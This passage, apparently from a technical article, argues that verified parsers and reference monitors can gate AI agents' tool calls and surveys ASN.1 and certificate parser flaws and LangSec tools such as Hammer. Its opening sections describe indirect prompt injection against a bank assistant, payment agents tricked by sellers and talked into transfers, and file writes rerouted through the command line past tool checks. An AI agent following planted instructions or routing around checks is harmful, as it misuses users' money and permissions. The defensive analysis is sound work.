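# Formally verified parsers as gatekeepers for the actions of AI agents

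## What stands between an AI agent and its tools

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that acts on other software as well as answering questions. It acts through tools, which are functions that look up an order, edit a file, run a command or send a payment. A structured request to use a tool is called a tool call. The language model produces this request as text, and a parser has to turn it into a definite instruction before anything happens. A parser is a program that reads bytes or text in a given format and either returns structured data or rejects the input. A formally verified parser comes with a machine-checked proof that it does this correctly for every possible input. Researchers have built such parsers for certificates and network messages, where the sender may be hostile. Tool calls are a newer kind of input with a similar problem, and a verified parser can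 do part of a gatekeeper's job there.

The threat from an AI agent can come from outsiders as well as from the model. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how today's coding agents give a single model the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the output of tools and the contents of files. The model cannot reliably tell which text came from whom, and the agent carries out its output with all the user's permissions. Anyone who can place text where an agent will read it therefore has some chance of steering what the agent does. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report from their own security firm's work that text in the description field of an incoming bank transfer could influence what the bank's assistant told the account holder. *Cybercriminals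 Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August 2026.

Agents also handle money now. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models a wallet and 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Three models passed 79 tasks without a payment or budget error, but nine of the 12 fell for a seller's trap at least once, most often a repeat charge or a quote above the list price. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people made 4,371 attempts to talk a payment agent into sending them money. Such a transfer fails if the model refuses to request it, or if a separate check blocks the request before the payment tool runs.

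Models have become fairly good at refusing malicious instructions. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested two Claude models that each operated a cryptocurrency wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions, and the models did not follow most of them. But both models proposed a deposit into a fake service advertised in the documentation, and a check outside the model blocked it. The sample is small, and the researchers had told the models that they were working on a test network, which may have made them more careful. In April 2026, Microsoft reported that more than one in four of 45 adversarial scenarios succeeded against agents whose only protection was safety rules in the prompt. Microsoft ran the test to introduce its own enforcement toolkit, so the exact rate deserves little weight. Even a low failure rate is a weak guarantee, though, because an attacker can usually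 try again.

### One refund, four questions

Suppose a customer tells a shop's support agent that a lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, and the model writes a request for a refund of $25.00, with the amount in cents:

```
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order": 48213, "amount": 2500}}
```

The name and arguments follow the pattern of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Under *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, a server publishes each tool's name and an input schema that lists its arguments and their types. The client, the software running the model, sends the request to the server in a `tools/call` message, and the server must validate the inputs before the tool runs.

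Microsoft points out that the protocol has no built-in step that checks whether this agent may make this call with these arguments. Whoever deploys the agent has to add one. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes the same gap in most current agent software, which executes the model's calls with little or no checking first. Suppose this shop has added a checker. The checker parses the message, compares the result with the shop's refund rules, and passes the message on to the payment system, which parses it again and moves the money.

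The request raises four questions: whether it is well formed, whether the checker and the payment system interpret it the same way, whether the shop's rules permit it, and whether it is harmless.

Whether the request is well formed depends only on the message and the format, not on any facts about lamps or customers. The braces must balance, and the order number and the amount must both be present and be whole numbers. A verified parser can fully check whether a request is well formed according to its description of the format.

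Getting the two programs to agree is harder, because the checker's builder may not control all the code involved. When two programs read the same input differently, it is called a parser disagreement. Suppose the refund amount is sent as the text "1.500". A program following German conventions reads this as fifteen hundred, while one following American conventions reads it as one and a half. The checker could approve a refund of $1.50 while the payment system sends $1,500, and neither program would report an error.

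The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now copies some fields of a call, including the tool's name, into the headers of the web request so that gateways can route calls without parsing the whole message. A gateway may then act on the header while the server executes the body. A malicious client could use this to show the gateway one operation and have the server carry out another, so servers must reject any request in which the two differ. A verified parser helps with this kind of problem by tying the checker's reading of a message to a written definition, but it does not change the parser in the system that carries out the action, such as a payment system.

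A request that both programs read correctly may still break the shop's rules. The order may belong to someone else, or the amount may exceed the price of the lamp. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tried to measure the difference between a well-formed call and a permitted one. They replayed recorded sequences of tool calls, with unsafe actions mixed in, under five levels of checking. Checking calls against their schemas blocked none of the unsafe actions, the same as no checking. Limits on the arguments and the number of calls blocked 60%, and adding approval steps raised that to 68%. The share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 13% with the limits, and to 7% with the approval steps.

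These figures come from simulated tools and a setup in which most tasks failed even with no checks, so they are weak evidence about real deployments. The zero is also a bit odd, since the injected faults included arguments of the wrong type, which a schema check ought to catch. The direction of the result is still expected, because a schema can't express a fact like who bought the lamp. Checking such facts is the job of a policy engine, which is software that uses written rules to decide whether to permit a request. Several groups have built policy engines for agents, and some have proved properties of them.

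A permitted action can still do harm. The refund may satisfy every rule even though the lamp is fine and the customer is lying, or it may be the thirtieth small refund to the same person this week. Microsoft notes that its toolkit judges each call separately and does not yet detect when a series of permitted calls does damage together. *Kairos* (2026) gives a more general reason why such harm is hard to prevent. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where the request came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on intentions. Nobody can specify these intentions in advance, so there is no specification to prove a program against.

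### What a proof adds to testing

A validator is a parser that only checks whether its input is valid, without building a data structure. The shop's checker needs a full parser because its rules refer to the amount and the order number, but a filter that only drops malformed messages could use a validator. A serializer does the reverse of a parser and writes structured data as bytes.

A specification states precisely what a program must do. For the refund parser, it could be that for every byte string *b* and every refund *r*, the parser returns *r* on input *b* exactly when *b* is a valid encoding of *r*. A separate definition spells out which encodings are valid. "Exactly when" means that any refund the parser returns must be correct and that the parser must accept every valid message. A parser that rejected everything would meet only the first requirement, and the shop would never pay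 a refund. A serializer is usually required to round-trip, which means that writing out any refund *r* and parsing the result gives back *r*.

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a program meets its specification on every input. Most software is tested instead, which shows only that it worked on the inputs somebody tried. When inputs are very small, tests can cover all of them. If a format stores the amount in four bytes, there are 256⁴ = 4,294,967,296 possible values, and a machine running a billion tests a second can try them all in under five seconds. With eight bytes there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, and the same machine would need about 585 years. The refund message above is 65 bytes long, and the number of possible 65-byte inputs has 157 digits.

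So testers have to choose what to test, and an attacker can look wherever they did not. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) made the same point about "tiger teams", groups of experts who try to break into a system. Such a team can reveal flaws, but Anderson concludes that if it finds none, "the security state of the system is unknown".

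A proof can cover every possible input by reasoning about an arbitrary one. Suppose a field starts with a number *n* that gives its length, and *r* bytes of the message remain. If the parser checks that *n* ≤ *r* before reading *n* bytes, it cannot read past the end of the message, whatever the value of *n*. The proof of a whole parser combines many such steps to cover every branch the program can take. People write these proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or F*, which checks each step.

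Verifying a parser does not correct mistakes in its specification. If a shop's definition of a valid refund requires the amount to be a whole number but doesn't require it to be positive, a verified parser will accept a refund of minus $25, because the proof only guarantees that the parser follows the definition.

### The reference monitor and the trusted base

The Air Force's problem in 1972 was that people with different security clearances needed to share one computer. Anderson and the expert panel behind the report assumed that one of those people was malicious and could run programs of their own. Their answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. They set three requirements for the mechanism:

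- It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker can simply alter it.
- Every access must go through it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because someone has to establish that it works correctly in all cases.

The panel compared Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the time, with this list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended that check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. The operating system did not itself qualify as the monitor during that work, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

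Work on AI agents uses almost the same model, with the agent in place of the malicious user. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), for instance, assumes an attacker who knows the policy and can influence the instructions and data the agent receives, but who cannot bypass the monitor or change its rules. Someone has to ensure that the attacker cannot do either. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act except through the monitor.

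A gate can easily leave some of an agent's actions unchecked. *Governed MCP* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that all 123 paths from an agent to the surrounding system passed through its gate. A new count on a running machine found 59 paths, 43 of them behind the gate, with full coverage only for tool calls and the functions that the runtime offers to agents. In experiments on three widely used coding agents, Li and colleagues found that the access checks sat in individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused could go through the command line instead. They also found that rules written into the prompt met none of Anderson's requirements. If the shop's support agent can reach the payment system by another route, it can bypass the refund checker.

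The requirements also apply to the code that parses the checker's input. The checker must read a request before judging it, and an attacker may have written some of the bytes it reads. If a malformed message can corrupt the parser's memory, the attacker may gain control of the checker, which is then no longer tamper-proof. If the parser reads a different refund from the one the payment system will pay, the check runs on the wrong request and the refund that goes out is never checked. The parser also adds to the checker's size, and for a complicated format it can easily be longer than the checker's rules. Parsers have a long record of both memory errors and misreadings.

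Even a fully proved checker depends on things that nobody has proved. Anderson already asked for compilers free of hidden trapdoors, or else an independent check of their output, and assumed that the hardware works and that the system identifies its users correctly. The parts that must work correctly for a proof to hold in practice, but are not themselves proved, are now called the trusted base, where "trusted" means only that people rely on them. For the refund checker, the trusted base would include the compiler, the operating system, the processor, the proof assistant, the specification, and the few lines of ordinary code that take a message from the network and hand it to the parser. If those lines forwarded a message that the parser had rejected, the shop would lose its protection even though the proof was still true.

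The verification boundary separates code that someone has proved correct from code that people merely trust. Its position varies greatly between systems. Yuan and colleagues treat the model as untrusted and both of their enforcement components, one that intercepts calls and one that judges them, as trusted. They support that trust with tests, and they exclude calls that bypass the interception. A verified parser would move the part of such a system that first handles the attacker's bytes from the trusted side of the boundary to the proved side.

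## How parsers fail: ASN.1 and certificates

Much of that record concerns ASN.1 (Abstract Syntax Notation One), a notation from the 1980s for describing structured data. The standard for X.509 certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the right website, uses ASN.1. So do standards for Kerberos logins, signed email, network management and the control messages of mobile phone networks. In Microsoft's *YAASN.1B (Yet-Another-ASN.1-Bug)*, the security engineer Michael Howard compares ASN.1 to a binary version of XML. Engineers write down the fields of a message and their types, and a compiler turns that description into code for handling the message. A description of the shop's refund could look like this:

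```
Refund ::= SEQUENCE {
    order   INTEGER,
    amount  INTEGER
}
```

Separate encoding rules determine which bytes travel over the network. The two relevant sets are the Basic Encoding Rules (BER) and the stricter Distinguished Encoding Rules (DER), which certificates use. Both encode a value as a tag that gives its type, then a length, then the value itself.

### A refund in eleven bytes

Under DER, a refund of $25.00 on order 48213 takes eleven bytes, shown here in hexadecimal (base 16):

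| Bytes | Part | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | tag | a sequence |
| 09 | length | its contents take nine bytes |
| 02 | tag | an integer |
| 03 | length | three bytes long |
| 00 BC 55 | value | 48213, the order |
| 02 | tag | an integer |
| 02 | length | two bytes long |
| 09 C4 | value | 2500, the amount in cents |

In hexadecimal, BC is 188 and 55 is 85, so the order number is 188 × 256 + 85 = 48,213. The zero byte in front is needed because a first bit of 1 marks an ASN.1 integer as negative. Without that byte, a parser would read the order number as −17,323.

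Three of the eleven bytes are lengths, and the sender chose all three. A safe parser has to check each length against the number of bytes left in the enclosing value. After the first integer's tag and length, seven bytes of the sequence are left. If the sender had given that integer a length of eight and more data followed the refund, a parser that checked only against the end of the message would read the first byte of that data as part of the integer.

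BER allows many ways to write the same length. A length up to 127 fits in one byte. For longer ones, the first byte is 128 plus the number of length bytes that follow. DER requires the shortest form, but BER allows the long form even for small numbers, with up to 126 length bytes, padded with leading zeros. A length of nine can therefore be written in 127 ways, including 09, 81 09 and 82 00 09. BER also lets a sequence leave its length unspecified and mark its end with two zero bytes. The lengths of the two integers in this refund can be written in 127 × 127 = 16,129 combinations, and the sequence's own length has at least 126 forms for each of them. The refund therefore has more than two million BER encodings, but only one in DER.

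A format is non-malleable if each value has exactly one valid encoding. Certificates need this property because a digital signature covers bytes. A program that parses a certificate and writes it out again must produce the same bytes, or the signature no longer matches. A blocklist that matches bad certificates by their bytes would also miss a copy encoded differently. Researchers have proved non-malleability for parts of DER, but many parsers accept BER where the standard requires DER.

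### Memory errors

A program written in a language like C manages its own memory, and little stops it from reading or writing outside the space it has set aside. OpenSSL, a C library that much of the internet's software uses for encryption and certificates, had several memory-handling flaws in its ASN.1 code in September 2003. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, described one in *OpenSSL ASN.1 parser insecure memory deallocation* (2003). The parser correctly rejected certain invalid structures, but then corrupted its own memory while discarding what it had already built. A remote attacker could use this flaw to crash the program. OpenSSL's developers did not know whether an attacker could also run their own code, but CERT/CC considered it possible.

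Rejecting bad input was not enough, because the clean-up code also handled the attacker's data. Before the September fixes, OpenSSL also exposed servers unnecessarily by accepting client certificates they had not requested.

Windows had its own ASN.1 library, which Microsoft repaired twice in early 2004. The February repair dealt with integer overflows, in which a result is too large for the space reserved for it and wraps round to a smaller number. If the program is calculating how much memory a field needs, it then sets aside too little and copies the field past the end of that memory. The April repair dealt with a double free, in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice and can corrupt its records of which memory is in use.

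In a Microsoft post, Howard counted about 18 security updates for ASN.1 parsing in two years. Five of his entries concern OpenSSL, three concern MIT's Kerberos software, and Windows and the network analyser Ethereal have two each. The rest include a web proxy, a commercial VPN, another ASN.1 library, and three entries that each cover several vendors. The post gives no figures for other formats, so it doesn't show whether ASN.1 was worse than, say, image files. But the flaws came from many unrelated teams, so carelessness at one company is a poor explanation. Howard blamed the complexity of the structures and advised programmers to review their code for integer overflows and buffer overruns.

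One of the multi-vendor entries concerns the Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP), which administrators use to monitor routers and servers and which encodes its messages in BER. The PROTOS project at the University of Oulu in Finland sent malformed SNMP messages to products from different makers and published the results in 2002. In *PKI Layer Cake*, Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009) recall that the project found a large number of vulnerabilities. They also suspected that some parsers at certificate authorities, the companies that issue certificates, had not been through that round of testing.

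In 2003, a British government agency's test suite for encrypted web connections exposed flaws in many implementations, most of them in ASN.1 parsing, according to CERT/CC's *Multiple vulnerabilities in SSL/TLS implementations* (2003). It lists more than two dozen vendors as affected, including Apple, Cisco, IBM and Red Hat. Many of them shipped OpenSSL, so the length of the list reflects both how widely that library was used and how many parsers were faulty. RSA Security, also on the list, judged that none of the issues were critical in its own products.

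### Exhaustion

A parser that accesses only its own memory can still bring a program down by using up the machine's time or space. ASN.1 values can be nested inside one another, so the natural way to parse them is with a function that calls itself for each inner value. Every unfinished call uses space on the stack, the memory that keeps track of running functions, and a sender needs only a few bytes to add another level of nesting.

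In OpenSSL 0.9.6k, certain ASN.1 sequences caused so many of these calls that the program crashed. CERT/CC's *OpenSSL 0.9.6k does not properly handle ASN.1 sequences* (2003) reports crashes only on Windows, and the newer 0.9.7 series did not have the flaw. Version 0.9.6k was a security release and was about five weeks old at the time.

The usual fix is to limit the depth of nesting. But the ASN.1 definition of a format may set no limit, in which case a parser that refuses a value nested ten thousand levels deep rejects valid input, and one that accepts every valid value may run out of stack. The specification of a verified parser therefore has to include the limit, so that a proof can show that the parser accepts every valid value without running out of stack.

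Software can fail on a certificate that it has parsed correctly. In CVE-2026-107496, a flaw from November 2026 (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws), OpenSSL could loop forever when encrypting a message to a certificate with a type of elliptic-curve key. To encrypt the message, OpenSSL draws random numbers until it gets one above zero and below a value taken from the certificate. If that value is 1, no such number exists. The fix makes key generation fail when there is no suitable number. The description reproduced in stack.watch's *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library* rates the flaw's severity as Low, because an attacker must get the program to encrypt to a certificate of the attacker's choosing.

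### Wrong and differing readings

Parsers can also fail without crashing, by returning the wrong data or data that another program reads differently. Certificates are especially vulnerable to this because at least two parties have to read the same name. A website's owner sends a certificate authority a public key and a name. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, often by emailing the domain's registered contact, and signs a certificate. Later, a visitor's browser compares the name in the certificate with the site's address. Kaminsky and colleagues found several ways the authority and the browser could read different names from the same bytes.

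The first involves repeated fields. A certificate's name held the website's address in a field called the "common name", and an applicant could include several of these fields. OpenSSL, as commonly used, returned only the first. Internet Explorer's library accepted all of them, and Firefox's accepted only the last. An authority that relied on OpenSSL could therefore check a domain that the applicant owned and sign a certificate that browsers would accept for someone else's domain.

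Parsers also disagreed about where a string ends. An ASN.1 string has an explicit length and can contain any byte, including zero, but C programs usually treat a zero byte as the end of a string. If a name had a zero byte in the middle, a certificate authority could read the whole name and check the domain at the end, while both browser libraries stopped at the zero byte and used only the part before it.

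Programs also disagreed about the labels of fields. ASN.1 identifies each kind of field by a series of numbers, such as 2.5.4.3 for a common name. Internet Explorer's library accepted padded versions of these numbers and let oversized ones wrap round to small ones, so it recognised a common name where other programs found an unknown field. Certificate authorities cannot verify most of what a name contains and have to ignore fields they do not recognise, so they would sign such a certificate without checking that field. The wrap-around is another integer overflow, but it made the library misread the field without corrupting memory.

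OpenSSL also had a problem when it wrote names out as text for people or scripts to check. While signing, it printed the fields separated by slashes but did not escape slashes within a field, so text inside an organisation's name could look like a separate common name. Two different names could produce the same printout, which is impossible with a serializer that round-trips, because parsing its output always recovers the original name.

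Kaminsky and colleagues did not measure how many authorities or browsers were exposed, and they published the paper as a draft. They divide the repairs between browser makers, library maintainers and certificate authorities. With repeated common names, it isn't even clear which program was wrong. As with the shop's checker and payment system, a proof about one program's parser would not have changed how the other program parsed.

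Lax parsing has also led programs to accept forged signatures. To check an RSA signature, a program raises it to a public exponent, which was often 3 in older keys, and takes the remainder after dividing by a large public number. The result should be a block of fixed padding followed by a small DER structure that identifies a hash function and contains the hash, a short fingerprint of the signed data. Only someone with the private key should be able to make a signature that produces this block.

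In 2006 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that this protection can fail if the program reads the block from the left and ignores any bytes after the hash. When the exponent is 3, an attacker can choose those bytes to forge a signature without the private key. OpenSSL was one of the affected libraries. In 2014 Antoine Delignat-Lavaud, a researcher at the French institute Inria, and a team at Intel independently found a variant in NSS, the library Firefox uses. NSS parsed the lengths inside the DER structure too leniently, which again left some bytes unchecked.

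A program can avoid the problem by not parsing the block. Instead, it can build the correct block from the data the signature should cover and compare the two byte by byte. The RSA standard described this method before 2006. The method relies on DER being non-malleable, because BER would allow many correct blocks.

### OpenSSL's record in 2026

OpenSSL's ASN.1 code has had more than two decades of repairs since then, and people are still finding flaws in it. For the whole library, stack.watch counts 68 flaws published in 2026 up to mid-November, many of them unrelated to parsing, compared with 18 in 2025. The rise probably comes more from better searching than from worse code, since several of the flaws also exist in versions that are years old. Some of the searching now involves AI. OpenSSL's own list, *Vulnerabilities*, credits a researcher working with Claude and Anthropic with finding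 the only flaw dated 9 June 2026 that it rates High.

CVE-2026-34180, from the same day, shows how little the causes have changed. A DER value can be longer than two gigabytes, but part of OpenSSL's decoder stored lengths in an integer type with a maximum of 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion, so larger lengths lost their upper bits. Usually the program then cut the value short. In the worst case, it treated the damaged length as an instruction to keep reading until the next zero byte, which could be past the end of the data. The program could then crash or copy unrelated memory into the parsed result.

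OpenSSL rates the flaw Low. It affects only 64-bit Unix-like systems, in these versions:

- 4.0 before 4.0.1
- 3.6 before 3.6.3
- 3.5 before 3.5.7
- 3.4 before 3.4.6
- 3.0 before 3.0.21
- 1.1.1 before 1.1.1zh
- 1.0.2 before 1.0.2zq

OSV's *CVE-2026-34180* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10, or High. The scoring formula heavily weights a crash that anyone on the network can cause without logging in, but it doesn't account for the two gigabytes an attacker must first send. OpenSSL's rating seems closer to the practical risk for a server that limits message size.

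OpenSSL published four other relevant flaws that day:

| Flaw | OpenSSL's rating | Cause | Affected series |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-45447 | High | An empty set in a signed message leads OpenSSL to release memory that the calling program still uses | 1.0.2 to 4.0 |
| CVE-2026-34182 | Moderate | OpenSSL does not properly check which cipher an encrypted message specifies, or the length of its authentication tag | 3.0 to 4.0 |
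| CVE-2026-7383 | Low | A size calculation overflows during text conversion | 1.0.2 to 4.0 |
| CVE-2026-42766 | Low | OpenSSL uses an optional field without checking that it is present | 1.0.2 to 4.0 |

The first fixed versions are the same as for CVE-2026-34180. In the text conversion flaw, 2³⁰ characters at four bytes each need 2³² bytes, which wraps round to zero in a 32-bit integer. OpenSSL then reserves a single byte but writes several gigabytes. OpenSSL's own certificate and network code cannot trigger this, so only programs that call the conversion directly with a huge input are at risk.

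Several other flaws arose where the rest of the program uses the parser's result. An ASN.1 tag gives the type of a value, but some of OpenSSL's code did not check it. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, describes CVE-2026-63076, a flaw of Moderate severity in versions 3.0 to 4.0. A function returned both the type of a field and a pointer to its contents, and the calling code checked only that the pointer was not null. A field of the wrong type could therefore crash the program. In January, OpenSSL (2026) had fixed a missing type check in code that verifies timestamps.

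JVN's *OpenSSLに複数の脆弱性* (2023), a Japanese government-backed notice, describes a more serious type confusion in OpenSSL, which parsed one kind of address in a certificate as one type but declared it as another. An attacker might use the mismatch to crash a program or read its memory, and OpenSSL rated the flaw High. To rule out flaws like this, a proof has to cover the code that uses the parsed data, or at least the types that pass between the parser and that code.

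One of the January flaws also came from a missing length check. ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2026-11352-2* (2026) records that, for certain encrypted messages, OpenSSL copied a value from the ASN.1 data into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it would fit. This could crash the program and might have let an attacker run code. The value could lie entirely within the message and still be too long for the buffer, so a parser needs to check a length against both the remaining input and the size of the buffer.

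The newest OpenSSL fixes came on 1 December 2026, when Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported 16 flaws, including a buffer overflow and a way to bypass the check of a server's name. *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenSSL* (2026), a notice from the French government's response team, CERT-FR, lists the affected versions as 4.1 before 4.1.1, 4.0 before 4.0.4 and 3.5 before 3.5.10.

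### What a memory-safe language removes

Rewriting a parser in a memory-safe language, such as Rust, Go or Java, takes far less work than proving it correct. These languages check every access to a list or buffer and prevent a program from using memory it has released. These protections would have prevented the memory corruption of 2003 and 2004 and the High-rated flaw of June 2026. The main exceptions are code marked as unsafe and C libraries that the program calls.

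A parser written in Rust can still crash. When a Rust program tries to read past the end of a buffer, it normally stops, which protects its memory but lets an attacker shut down a service. Rust also requires programmers to handle the possibility that an optional field is missing, but they can do so by stopping the program.

Resource exhaustion mostly remains a problem as well. A recursive parser can run out of stack in any of these languages, and a loop that ends only when it reaches an impossible number will run forever. Programmers have to set limits on depth, size and time themselves.

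Memory safety does almost nothing to prevent parsers from misreading their input. Two Java programs can disagree about which of several common names in a certificate counts. Confusion over zero bytes is less likely because strings in memory-safe languages have explicit lengths, but it can return if a program passes the name to a C library. Integer overflow remains a partial risk because Java's ordinary integer arithmetic wraps around silently, as does Rust's by default in release builds. If someone translated the code behind CVE-2026-34180 into Rust and kept the conversion that loses the upper bits, the program would no longer read past the end of its data, but it could still truncate the value and report success.

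The signature forgery has turned up in Python, a memory-safe language. In 2016 the maintainers of the Python-RSA library fixed a version of Bleichenbacher's 2006 flaw.

Neither a safe language nor a proof that covered only DER would have prevented CVE-2026-34182, because the forged message can be well-formed. It can contain a valid code for a cipher that provides no authentication, or a one-byte authentication tag, which a random guess matches one time in 256.

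## Hammer: parsers built from a grammar, without proofs

OpenSSL's maintainers have mostly repaired such flaws one at a time. Research in language-theoretic security, or LangSec, tries to prevent them by changing how programmers write parsers. According to *Seventy Years of Parsing* (Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, 2026), LangSec's central claim is that vulnerabilities arise when a program allows inputs that its programmer did not expect.

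LangSec's remedy starts with a grammar, a set of rules that defines exactly which inputs are valid. The program should check the whole input against the grammar before any other code acts on it. If a shop's software marks an order as refunded and only then finds that the amount is malformed, it has already carried out part of an invalid request. LangSec researchers call code that mixes checking and processing a shotgun parser.

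They also want formats to be simple, so that parsers need little computational power. Lucas and colleagues appeal to the principle of least privilege, which says that code handling untrusted input should be able to do only what its job requires. If a parser can carry out arbitrary computation, an attacker may be able to program it through its input.

In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues sort input-handling bugs into parser disagreements and "insufficient recognition", in which a program's checks don't establish what the rest of its code assumes. NSS, for example, left some bytes of a signature unchecked.

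### Comparing two grammars

Ideally, the builder of the shop's refund checker could use a program to determine whether the checker's grammar and the payment system's grammar accept the same messages. No program can do this for every pair of context-free grammars, a very common kind. Each rule of a context-free grammar defines what one named part may consist of, wherever that part appears. Rules can refer to themselves, so a few of them can describe lists nested to any depth.

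A program can look for a difference between two grammars by trying every string in order of length until it finds one that only a single grammar accepts. If the grammars are equivalent, this search never ends, and mathematicians have proved that no other method gives the right answer for every pair. People can still prove that two particular grammars are equivalent.

The problem is decidable for some smaller classes of grammar, including those that a parser can process from left to right without guessing. This is one reason LangSec researchers prefer simple formats. Two grammars can accept the same strings but divide them into different parts, so Lucas and colleagues distinguish equality from structural equivalence, which also requires the same parse tree. Even with structurally equivalent grammars, one program could read "1.500" as fifteen hundred and another as one and a half, because programs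 usually convert text to numbers after parsing.

The theorem also assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily long. With a maximum message size, a program could in principle compare the two grammars on every message, but there are usually far too many messages to check. In practice, the payment system may also have no written grammar to compare, only code.

Length fields cause a different problem, because context-free grammars cannot describe them in general. Every sufficiently long string in a context-free language contains one or two pieces that can be repeated, the same number of times each, without making the string invalid. This is not true of a format with a decimal number followed by that many letters, such as `3aaa`. Each repetition adds a fixed number of letters, but each extra digit makes the number about ten times larger, so the number soon stops matching the letter count. If the field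 has a fixed size, a grammar can list every length separately, but that takes 256 cases for one byte and 65,536 for two.

Jakoby, Leuther and Lucks (LangSec Workshop, *Papers & Slides*, 2021) suggest that this explains why programmers so often write parsers for formats with length fields by hand and get them wrong. They show how to transform such data so that tools for context-free languages can process it.

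Lucas and colleagues sorted common formats by the grammars that can describe them:

| Format | Simplest class in the survey known to fit |
|---|---|
| Web addresses (URIs) | Regular, which needs only a fixed amount of memory |
| JSON | Visibly pushdown, which allows nesting between fixed opening and closing symbols |
| ASN.1 | Calc-regular, which adds length fields to regular grammars |
| PNG images, TCP/IP packets | Calc-regular, with a separate check of the checksums |
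| HTTP/1.1 requests, Protocol Buffers | Context-sensitive, with some simpler classes still an open question |
| PDF | None short of a general-purpose computer |

The refund request is in JSON, which a visibly pushdown grammar can describe. Whether two such grammars accept the same inputs is decidable, so tool calls are a fairly favorable case. The entry for ASN.1 looks a little generous, because calc-regular expressions cannot refer to themselves and the entry presumably holds only if nesting is limited.

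### A small parser in Hammer

Hammer is a C library of parser combinators, functions that build larger parsers out of smaller ones. The security researcher Meredith Patterson, who co-wrote *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, and a developer known as Thequux first presented it in 2012, according to *Hammer and Tongs*, a project page from the German hackers' association CCC.

Suppose the shop also sends short binary messages to its warehouse. Each starts with R for a refund or C for a cancellation, followed by the order number in digits and a colon. Then comes one byte that gives the length of the item's name, and the name itself in lower-case letters. Four lines describe this format in Hammer:

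```
kind  = h_choice(h_ch('R'), h_ch('C'), NULL);
order = h_many1(h_ch_range('0', '9'));
item  = h_length_value(h_uint8(), h_ch_range('a', 'z'));
msg   = h_sequence(kind, order, h_ch(':'), item, h_end_p(), NULL);
```

`h_ch` matches one particular character, and `h_ch_range` matches any character in a range. `h_choice` tries alternatives, `h_many1` repeats a parser one or more times, and `h_sequence` runs several parsers in order. `h_length_value` reads a number with its first parser and then runs its second parser exactly that many times. `h_end_p` succeeds only at the end of the input, and `NULL` marks the end of a list of arguments. These lines only build a tree of functions, which the program later runs to parse each message.

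A refund for a lamp is twelve bytes: the characters `R48213:`, a byte with the value 4, and the characters `lamp`. The choice matches the R. The repetition consumes five digits and stops at the colon, which the next parser matches. `h_length_value` reads the 4 and matches four letters. No bytes remain, so `h_end_p` succeeds, and the program receives a tree that contains the R, the digits, the colon and the letters.

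Suppose the length byte is 40 and everything else stays the same. The letter parser succeeds four times, then fails because the input has run out. This makes `h_length_value` and the whole sequence fail, so the program receives no data. If the length byte were 3, the parser would stop after `lam`, and `h_end_p` would fail because a letter is left over. If the programmer forgot `h_end_p`, the parser would accept this message and ignore the last letter, much as some libraries ignored the bytes after the hash in a forged signature.

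Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw from 2014, came from a missing length check. A client could send a little data with a large stated length, and OpenSSL would send back that many bytes, including some from its own memory. Slides from TCIPG (2015), a research project on power grid security, present a single call to Hammer's `h_length_value`, with a two-byte length, as the fix.

The grammar can still be wrong. Without the colon, a length byte of 52 would look like the digit 4, and Hammer would parse it as part of the order number.

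### Bits and backends

Many binary formats pack several fields into one byte or spread one field across two. For example, the Space Packet Protocol, which spacecraft use, has an 11-bit identifier. A C programmer would normally extract it with shifts and masks, which are easy to get wrong. In Hammer, `h_bits` reads a field of a given number of bits, and the library tracks the position within the byte.

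Hammer also separates the grammar from the algorithm that applies it. Upstanding Hackers' *Hammer*, the library's own introduction, lists five of these algorithms, or backends:

- Packrat tries alternatives in order and remembers the result of each attempt, so it does not repeat work.
- LL(k) chooses a rule by looking up to *k* symbols ahead.
- LALR puts symbols on a stack and combines them when they complete a rule.
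- GLR works like LALR but follows several possibilities at once when the grammar leaves a choice open.
- The regular-expression backend handles patterns without unlimited nesting.

A programmer can time every suitable backend on sample inputs and choose the fastest. Not every backend suits every grammar, and according to documentation hosted by Tearforge, compiling a grammar for a particular backend can fail. The warehouse parser needs Packrat because of its length field. Cavanagh and Taylor's *Apache Daffodil for Network Traffic Validation*, which compared Hammer with two other tools in 2026, found that bit fields also need Packrat.

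Switching backends can also change which inputs a parser accepts. Packrat commits to the first alternative that matches, while a context-free grammar allows any of them. If a format is either `a` or `ab`, followed in both cases by the end of the input, Packrat matches `a`, finds a `b` where the input should end, and rejects `ab`. A context-free parser accepts it. Two programs could therefore use the same Hammer grammar and accept different inputs. Programmers can avoid this by writing alternatives that do not overlap.

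### Length and offset fields in Nail and Daffodil

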